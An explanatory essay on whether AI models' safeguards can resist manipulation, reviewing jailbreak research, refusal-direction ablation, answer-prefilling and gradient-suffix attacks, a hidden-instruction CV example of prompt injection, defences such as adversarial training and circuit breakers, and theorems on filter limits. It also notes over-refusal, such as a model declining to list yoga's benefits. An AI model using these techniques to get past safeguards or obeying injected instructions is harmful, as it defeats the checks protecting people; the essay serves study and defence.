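# Can AI Models' Safeguards Be Made Resistant to Manipulation, and What Evidence Would Show It?

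## What are model-level safeguards, and what would count as resistance?

AI safeguards are technical measures that stop an AI model from giving dangerous help, such as a workable route to a nerve agent, even to someone trying to extract it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly defines them as steps developers take "to prevent users eliciting harmful information or actions from models". Model-level safeguards are trained into the model itself, while others are separate software that the company offering the model runs around it. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

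People get past safeguards by wording their requests cleverly, training the model further, or editing it directly. Which of these an attacker can do depends on how much access the developer provides.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model generates text one fragment, or "token", at a time. It calculates which tokens are likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The calculation uses billions of numbers called the model's weights. The whole model is a file of these weights plus some fairly standard software to run it.

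Developers set a model's weights in stages. During pretraining, they feed the model text from across the internet for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights each time the model makes a wrong prediction. The resulting base model has absorbed a good deal of chemistry and virology and has no particular tendency to withhold it. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the usual ways of teaching refusal at this stage. Developers write sample refusals for the model to imitate. They also ask people which of two answers is better, or have another AI system judge using a written set of principles, and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. Most developers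 combine these methods.

A trained refusal is a learned tendency to decline harmful requests. No line of code enforces it. The tendency is spread through the same weights that store the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model is capable of. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the old capabilities, and a little further fine-tuning can bring them back. If so, a model that refuses a harmful request still has the knowledge to answer it.

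A developer can instead limit what the model knows. Data filtering removes dangerous material before pretraining, so the model never learns it. Unlearning tries to suppress the material afterwards. Both make the model less useful for legitimate work, since the pathogen research that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a model may piece together a dangerous capability from harmless-looking text that the filter let through.

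### What travels with a download

Trained refusals and missing knowledge are properties of the model's weights. The provider's other safeguards run on its own servers. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems, inspect requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and block what looks dangerous. Account monitoring checks a customer's conversations for signs of misuse so that the provider can cut that customer off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between a "model" and a "system". It classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and other components.

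An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The download includes any refusal habits or knowledge gaps in the weights, but not the provider's classifiers or the staff who watch for abuse. Some developers also publish classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, but the person running the model decides whether to switch them on, and an attacker will not. The developer also cannot repair a model after releasing it, because old copies stay in circulation and nobody has to install an update.

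### Three levels of access

Suppose a developer decides that its model must never explain how to fold a paper crane, and trains it to refuse.

Most users can only send prompts, through a chat window or from their own software through a programming interface. When the model declines a request for a crane, the user can reword the request, disguise it, or split it into innocent-looking questions about creases and corners. The developer has its full set of defences against these attempts: the trained refusal, a classifier that checks the question, another that checks the answer and may detect a crane however the user asked for it, and the ability to close the account.

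Some providers also sell a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends prompts to that copy without holding the weights. A customer who wants cranes can upload examples in which the model explains forbidden folds. The Frontier Model Forum says the number of harmful examples that can undo refusal training is "sometimes just dozens". But the provider can also screen the uploaded data, compare the model's behaviour before and after training, and keep its classifiers running on the finished copy. These safeguards may still stop the customer from getting a crane even if fine-tuning has removed the trained refusal.

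A user who has the full weights can run the model on a private machine, where nobody else reads the prompts. The user can also fine-tune it on anything or alter its internal activity while it runs. The model's trained refusal is then the only safeguard left, and it is weak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk on his team's work at the AI Security Institute, Xander Davies said that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

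Withholding knowledge from the model holds up better here. If the developer filtered every page about origami out of the pretraining data, the model still can't explain how to fold a crane after its refusal is removed. The user would have to train it on folding manuals or paste one into the prompt, and someone who already has the manual has less need of the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, cites a test in which filtering biohazard text out of the pretraining data made a model over 10 times more resistant to learning biohazard-related capabilities through fine-tuning than defences added after pretraining did. Researchers call this property tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives changes to the model's weights or internal activity.

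The levels overlap a little. A thief who steals a closed model's weights has full access to it, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Attackers can also study an open-weight model for as long as they like to find weaknesses that a similar closed model shares.

### Jailbreaks and how studies count them

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. One that extracts a single bad answer and never works again is a minor problem. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because they can be reused and work on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cyberattacks.

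Researchers draw that line in different places. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of leading models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. Davies uses a definition closer to what an attacker needs, requiring the jailbreak to keep working throughout a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. A jailbreak could meet the 75% threshold on isolated questions and still fail partway through a long project.

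A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence it faces. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. Some included scripted follow-up messages, but these attacks were still static because the script does not depend on the model's replies. They excluded what they call dynamic methods, which repeatedly query the live model and use its responses to refine the attack. Dynamic methods cost much more to run, but they also tend to keep working against the best-defended models after static attacks have stopped working.

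The usual summary number is the attack success rate, and it means little until a study says what it is a share of. It can be the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of harmful requests that the attack unlocks, and either way the number of tries matters. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards around half the time when they have 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, and setting that to one half gives a *p* of about 7%. So the same safeguard could appear in one study as "7% attack success" and in another as "50%". (Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from refusals.)

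The rate also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 examples and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes.

### Prompt injection is a different problem

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection the hostile instructions typically arrive in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter has asked for nothing improper. Training the model to refuse dangerous topics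 doesn't help, because approving a CV looks harmless.

The weakness exists because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks it is quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it for jailbreaks. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his definition, under which an attack is prompt injection only if it involves joining trusted and untrusted text. Usage is still unsettled, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put jailbreaking under "direct prompt injection" in a taxonomy of attacks, which Willison called a misclassification. Because the two attacks differ, the falling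 success rates for prompt injection in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are weak evidence on whether a determined user can persuade a model to help with a weapon.

### Four readings of "significantly resistant"

The claim that a model's safeguards are significantly resistant to manipulation could mean any of these:

1. No attack exists that gets past them (the no-attack reading).
2. A search of a stated size and kind finds no universal jailbreak (the search reading).
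3. Breaking them costs an attacker more than the help is worth (the cost reading).
4. The expected harm that remains, with the safeguards in place, is below a stated limit (the harm reading).

If resistance means that no attack succeeds, one working jailbreak is enough to show that a model isn't resistant. Davies reported a 100% success rate across the frontier systems his team had tested by December 2025. Over six months, however, the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. That is large progress if resistance is measured by the time and effort an attack takes, but none under the first definition.

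On the search reading, evidence of resistance is only as strong as the search for attacks. Around the end of June 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 static attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. They had assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) had assembled the other 500. Yet in April the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before June; Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, note that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Or the institute's team may have used stronger methods. Either way, a claim that GPT-5.5 resisted attack needs to include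 the date and describe the attack.

Some dollar estimates exist for the cost reading. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using its toolkit would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for the model Grok 4.5, and probably more than $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, if one exists that the toolkit can find. These figures measure how hard the search is and are not market prices. The cost reading also depends on what the help is worth to the attacker. Spending $14,000 might deter a lone amateur but would be trivial for a state weapons programme. And if a rival model gives the same help for $58, breaking Fable 5 isn't worth the money to anyone, so Fable 5 could count as resistant on the cost reading without the public being any safer.

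Fable 5 also shows that the readings can lead to different conclusions about the same incident. CNAS reports that in June 2026 researchers at Amazon and several other companies got past the model's safeguards, apparently extracting information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". If that description is right, the model failed on the no-attack reading, but the incident did not count against it on the search reading. Whether it failed on the harm reading is unclear, because even a narrow jailbreak can give an attacker the one answer they were missing.

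Expected harm is roughly the number of people who try to bypass the safeguards, times the share who succeed, times the extra damage each success makes possible. The extra damage depends on uplift, which is how much more the model helps an attacker than existing tools do. If resistance is judged by expected harm, a small, old model may pass even if the first jailbreak anyone tries works, because it can't provide anything dangerous. A highly capable model that takes weeks to jailbreak could still fail if a single success is harmful enough.

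Developers' policies come closest to this last reading. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model, and Anthropic's, which aims to bring risk down "to acceptable levels". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such policies typically contain no explicit numerical threshold. A developer can still argue that its model is safe enough, usually in a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence), but outsiders have no stated limit to check the argument against.

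## Why do trained refusals give way, and can better training fix it?

Safety training shapes a model's weights alongside pretraining and training to follow instructions. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this combination, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Objectives compete when a user's instructions make it hard for the model to be both obedient and safe. Someone who wants the forbidden paper crane might add rules about the style of the answer that look harmless but prevent a normal refusal. The model has learned both to follow such rules and to refuse forbidden requests, and sometimes it follows the rules instead of refusing.

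Mismatched generalisation means that a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training never taught it to refuse. Pretraining teaches the model to read rare languages, codes and odd file formats, but safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary prose.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when asked plainly. An attack that dictated an agreeable opening for the answer worked on 22%, but on only 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and the reverse of those rules worked on none. These comparisons suggest that the attacks succeeded for the reason the theory gives, rather than because any extra text confuses the model.

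Combined attacks worked much better. The strongest got GPT-4 to comply with 94% of the requests and Claude with 81%, and for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Developers have since trained models against many of these attacks, but that training may not protect against combinations of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that techniques a model resists individually can still succeed together, because its safety training included nothing like the combination.

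### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Each token of an answer depends on the tokens before it, so the opening strongly influences the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

They then took base models, which had no safety training, and started their answers with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma. In the text used to train base models, people who begin by declining usually go on declining, so the models continue the refusal. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it changes little more than how an answer begins.

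The arithmetic shows why this is fragile. Write *x* for a harmful request, *h* for a harmful answer and *h*₁ for the answer's first token. Then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can push the whole product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. If the second factor stays near 1, anything that gets the model to produce the first token will probably get it to produce the rest. Qi and colleagues checked for this by comparing the next-token predictions of safety-trained models with those of their base models at each token in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

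If this account is right, refusals should fail when an attacker controls or disturbs the opening of the answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Sampling answers under varied randomness settings, without changing the request, produced harmful answers to 54.9% of requests. The account also helps explain why a little fine-tuning can undo a refusal, since only the opening needs to change.

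Ordinary training does little to correct the problem. People who write sample answers don't start explaining something harmful and then refuse halfway through. Once a model reliably refuses at the start, it almost never produces a harmful opening for training to penalise.

### One direction in the model's activity

Researchers can also look for refusal inside the model. At each layer of its calculation, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction in the space that points from the harmless average to the harmful one.

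In each of 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, they found a single direction of this kind that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it from the model's activity stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a similar direction from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and uses it to add and remove refusals in the same way.

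This finding suggests that anyone who holds a model's weights could permanently delete the refusal direction. It also sheds some light on attacks by prompt. Arditi and colleagues took a string of characters that reliably jailbroke a small Qwen model and attached it to 128 harmful instructions. Activity along the refusal direction dropped to about the level that harmless instructions produce, whereas a random string of the same length left it high. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their focus from the harmful instruction to the string, which may explain the drop. The researchers tested only one string on one model and did not present the result as a full explanation.

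*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two of the main later findings that complicated this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbreak may therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

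Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including refusals on safety grounds and replies that a question is incomplete. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated), but pushing the model along any of them had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. Pushing a model harder toward refusal therefore does not make it better at telling which requests it should refuse.

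The three accounts are compatible. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction at the tokens just before the answer begins, which is where a model would have to select the kind of opening that Qi and colleagues found decisive. Wei and colleagues explain why a prompt can lead the model to start complying when it should refuse.

### What prompt attacks exploit

There are thousands of attacks on trained refusals, but most belong to a few classes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the training weakness they exploit, which is more informative than sorting by how the prompt looks.

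Reframing and persuasion leave the request readable but change its apparent purpose. The user says the crane is for a school lesson or a character in a novel, or claims to be a safety inspector. These attacks exploit the model's training to be helpful. They are hard to train away because some of the stories are true, and a model that refused everyone who mentioned a classroom would also refuse real teachers.

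Obfuscation uses codes, uncommon languages or sensitive words split into pieces to disguise a request, so that it avoids triggering a trained refusal but the model can still understand it. It relies on mismatched generalisation, so it only works on a model capable enough to decode the message. Unusual answer formats can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that a model refuses less when it has to answer with a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

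Automated search replaces the human attacker with a program that tries many variations of a request and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying. Some programs use a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. Others use gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would shift the output. An attacker can calculate gradients only with access to the model's weights.

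Gradient search on language models became practical in 2023. Until then, jailbreaks had depended on human ingenuity, and attempts to automate them had mostly failed. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used gradient search to find a suffix, typically gibberish, to attach to a harmful request. They searched for a suffix that made the model more likely to begin its answer agreeably, rather than one that made a complete harmful answer more likely. This exploited the weakness that Qi and colleagues described a year later. To make the suffix reusable, they searched across many requests and several small open models at once.

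The attack produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours in Vicuna, one of the open models. Suffixes developed on the open models also worked on commercial models whose weights the team had never seen. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers and so resembled those models.

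Attackers cannot rely on such transfer. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) took suffixes from one open model and tried them on a newer one, Qwen3-8B, where the suffixes worked for only 15% of harmful requests.

### Training against known attacks

The most direct remedy is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model, add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct response, train again and repeat. Ordinary training minimises the average error E[L(*f*(*x*), *y*)], where *f* is the model, *x* an input, *y* the right response and L the penalty for getting it wrong. Adversarial training minimises

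E[max over *t* in *T* of L(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)],

where *T* is the set of disguises an attacker might apply without changing what the right response is. The model has to do well against the worst disguise in the set.

But nobody can write down *T*. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, compares the result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find new ones.

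Adversarial training can make models much more resistant to a known set of attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study led by FAR.AI, used gradient search to attack models trained for simple classification tasks such as spotting spam. It measured the attack success rate as the share of correctly classified examples that the attack turned into errors. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut this rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

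However, the protection depended on where the hostile string appeared in the prompt. Howe and colleagues had trained the models on strings placed at the end. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the string was moved slightly earlier, but no model reliably did when it was moved to the beginning.

This kind of training can also make chat models refuse harmless requests. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack they tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. But it also refused a harmless request that used the same role-play framing, and other kinds of attack still worked on it.

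### Making refusals deeper

If refusals fail because they depend on the opening of the answer, developers can train the model to recover from a bad opening. Qi and colleagues did this with 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts out harmful, then switches to a refusal. The switch came at a random point within the first 100 tokens. They mixed in ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful.

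After this training, supplying five tokens led Llama-2-7B-Chat into a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and supplying 40 tokens did so 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Attacks that varied the randomness settings succeeded on 11.3% of requests, down from 54.9%. The success rate of gradient search fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. Judges preferred the model's answers to a reference model's slightly less often than before, 49.5% of the time compared with 51.8%.

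Newer methods make safeguards work deeper into an answer without such artificial examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly they then suppress unsafe tokens at each position in an answer. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. The models also better resisted answer openings supplied to them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer. This exposes a clear signal, already in the model, of whether the content is harmful, and the signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer goes on.

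These methods help when the model can detect that an answer has gone wrong. They help less against persuasion, because a model that treats the user's cover story as true may not detect anything to correct.

Circuit breakers also target the answer in progress, but work on the model's internal activity instead of its words. The method, presented in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), trains the model so that when it begins producing harmful content, its internal activity moves away from the pattern needed to continue. Another part of the training keeps the activity steady the rest of the time. The method is appealing because developers need not anticipate every disguise for a harmful request, since all of them have to end in the same harmful content. However, leaving out the part of the training that preserves normal refusals made the model more robust but less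 capable. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, undercut the strongest claims for the method by breaking these models 100% of the time with an attack that manipulates the numbers representing the input.

### Teaching the model whose instructions count

An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares existing models to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights. It proposes that models should follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. The developer's rules outrank the user's requests, which outrank anything in a web page. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 to follow this ranking, using artificial conflicts between the levels.

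The method suits prompt injection best, where the hostile text comes from a source with no authority. It also helps when a user tries to cancel the developer's rules. It helps less when the user invents a reason why the rules permit the request, because then the instructions don't openly conflict.

Even on the instruction conflicts that hierarchy training is meant to handle, better results can overstate the improvement. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and reports that one component of the method mainly changed how readily the model refused, and did much less for its accuracy in resolving conflicts. The hierarchy also needs the surrounding software to label every piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to trust privileged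 text makes a forged label more useful to an attacker.

### Teaching the model to reason about the rules

Most safety training shows a model examples of good behaviour and leaves it to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety rules and trains it to work through them before it answers. They reported that their models became harder to jailbreak and refused fewer harmless requests. This combination is unusual because refusals of harmful and harmless requests often rise together, but it makes sense if the models became better at judging requests and not merely more reluctant to answer.

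Models trained with deliberative alignment retain the knowledge they gained in pretraining. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in these models to their base models. The method also uses more computing time on each request, because the model must generate its reasoning before it answers.

### Later training can undo earlier gains

Developers usually continue training a model after its safety training, and this can weaken the safety training's effect. Ehghaghi and colleagues studied Tulu 3, an open model with a published version from each stage of its training. They attacked each version using stock templates, rewriting by another model, and gradient search. They also ran these attacks on Qwen3-4B and on a version of it with extra reinforcement learning for safety. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests for which each attack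 succeeded within ten steps.

| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 after imitating sample answers | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| Tulu 3 after learning from preferences | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 90% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 98% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 83% | 75% | 67% |

Tulu 3 was most robust after the earliest of these stages and became less robust with each later one, although people normally use the final version. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B much more resistant to rewriting attacks, but it barely helped against template attacks and made the model more vulnerable to gradient search, so a developer who tested only rewriting attacks would have reported a clear success.

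### Are more capable models harder to break?

Size alone has not stopped refusals from failing, although one might hope that a smart enough model would recognise a trick. Howe and colleagues tested models ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, gradient search fooled the smallest model almost every time and the 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's earlier account of the project, reports that chance differences between training runs could affect robustness more than a doubling in size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

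Larger models need fewer examples to become robust through adversarial training, but Howe and colleagues found that attackers still had the advantage against any given model. If the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate without doubling theirs. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually require less computing power than attack if the trend continued. However, that projection goes far beyond the evidence, which comes from small models sorting emails and reviews.

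Greater model size also protects against some attacks more than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attacking the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with a 50% success rate took 20 times as much compute as attacking the 0.5-billion-parameter version when they used gradient search, but only 2.8 times as much when they used templates. Part of the increase arises because a larger model takes more compute to run. Templates still got the larger version to comply with 94% of harmful requests, and they are the method an unskilled attacker would use.

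Evidence from leading models points the same way. Davies compared models' resistance in a public jailbreaking competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models did slightly better, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He also described a single model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful topics. Because the model was the same, its general capability can't explain the difference, which Davies credits to the developer's targeted work on biology. Such work can include classifiers as well as extra training.

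Greater capability can create new vulnerabilities. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave unclear replies to 91% of requests written in one common encoding, and harmful answers to 3%. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and gave harmful answers to 34%. The researchers concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Does more reasoning help?

Giving models more time to reason looks more promising than making them larger. Zaremba and colleagues tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with varying amounts of reasoning and no adversarial training for the tasks. In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring an attacker's message planted in the prompt. The attacker's success rate fell toward zero in many of these cases as reasoning increased.

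With requests for harmful information, however, automated search often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably stop these attacks. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law, but cannot settle what a vague law means. The rules on dangerous information are often vague, because the same fact may help both a student and a poisoner.

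Reasoning also helps less when the attack distorts the input itself. On a set of manipulated images, the largest amount of reasoning tested lowered the attack success rate against a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model must already be robust enough to understand the manipulated input before it can reason usefully about it. The researchers told image-reading models to ignore any text in a picture, then used gradient search to make the models repeat that text. They measured the search's remaining error after 100 steps, with higher error meaning a harder attack. The instruction made the attack easier on a model without adversarial training, lowering the error from 6.4 to 2.9, but raised the error from 13.5 to 21.2 for the most robust model.

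Results for commercial models are also mixed. Turning on reasoning usually makes a jailbreak less likely to work, but some models have immediately accepted the attacker's framing and used the extra reasoning to write a more detailed harmful answer.

The effect of longer reasoning also depends on who can see it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also benefit from thinking longer, as long as the attacker sees only the final answer. When the attacker could access the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A company can hide those steps from its customers, but anyone running an open-weight model can read everything it generates.

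## Does theory rule out safeguards that cannot be broken?

Every training method described so far fails to stop some attacks. Developers may not have found the right method yet, or no such method may exist. Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems that suggest none exists, though each rests on assumptions that a real system may not meet. Others have proved that some safeguards will always stop a narrow kind of attack.

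### Why a long enough prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

A language model learns from many kinds of writers, and when a prompt suggests one kind, the model tends to continue it as that kind of writer would. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) builds a theorem on this tendency. It describes a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Safety training makes the badly behaved part's share very small, but not zero.

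A prompt changes the shares. Every sentence that the badly behaved part would be more likely to write counts as evidence for that part, and the evidence adds up:

log-odds after *k* sentences = starting log-odds + *k* × average shift per sentence.

Suppose the odds of bad behaviour start at one to a million, a log-odds of about −13.8, and each sentence the attacker writes adds 0.5 to the log-odds. After 28 sentences the odds are about even, and after 37 they are about 100 to 1 in favour of bad behaviour. If more safety training made the badly behaved part a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 14 more sentences. If the developer generated 100 answers each time and kept the best-behaved one, the attacker would need about nine more.

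The theorem applies only if the badly behaved part is a distinct way of writing that stays bad whatever the prompt. The two parts must also keep differing by some minimum amount per sentence, however long the text becomes. If that difference faded quickly enough, extra sentences would stop helping the attacker. The theorem covers only a model on its own, with fixed weights and no filter around it.

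Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract a badly behaved part from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and prompted the original with sentences the copy wrote. The original turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, close to the number their formula gave. Across the behaviours they studied, they estimated shifts of 5 to 20 per sentence, far more than the 0.5 in the example. The shift was about five times smaller in a version without safety training. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out, although this is only the researchers' conjecture.

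Being disagreeable takes no special knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence about weapons. A model that had never learned virology could adopt the manner of a bioweapons expert and still get the virology wrong.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) argues for a different kind of limit. It treats a model's behaviour as a very smooth function of its input. If two functions this smooth agree throughout even a small region, they must agree everywhere, so no model can exactly match one target on harmful inputs and a different target on harmless ones. But the proof does not rule out a model that comes very close to both.

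### Filters that are weaker than the model

The prompts in Wolf and colleagues' proof are samples of bad behaviour, so a filter that read them before the model did might recognise them easily. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models no fast prompt filter can be reliable. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect its weights or internal activity. The assumption about speed is reasonable, because a company that trusted an equally powerful filter could use it instead of the model. The filter must also let ordinary prompts through, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

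The proof hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that keeps a message unreadable until someone has done a set amount of computing. In the version they use, the solver squares a number *r* over and over, *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*:

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers that multiply to give *n*. The theorem assumes that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so extra computers would not speed this up. Cryptographers widely believe this but have not proved it.

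The attacker encrypts the harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A program that writes text uses random digits to choose its words, so the attacker gives it these digits instead, and it produces a prompt that reads like any other. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

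This proves that such a model could exist, not that any current model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be "contrived", since it looks for a hidden puzzle in every prompt and obeys what it finds, but argue that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have caused real losses, including the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts. No responsible developer would build such a model on purpose, so the theorem matters most to people who must supervise a model they don't trust.

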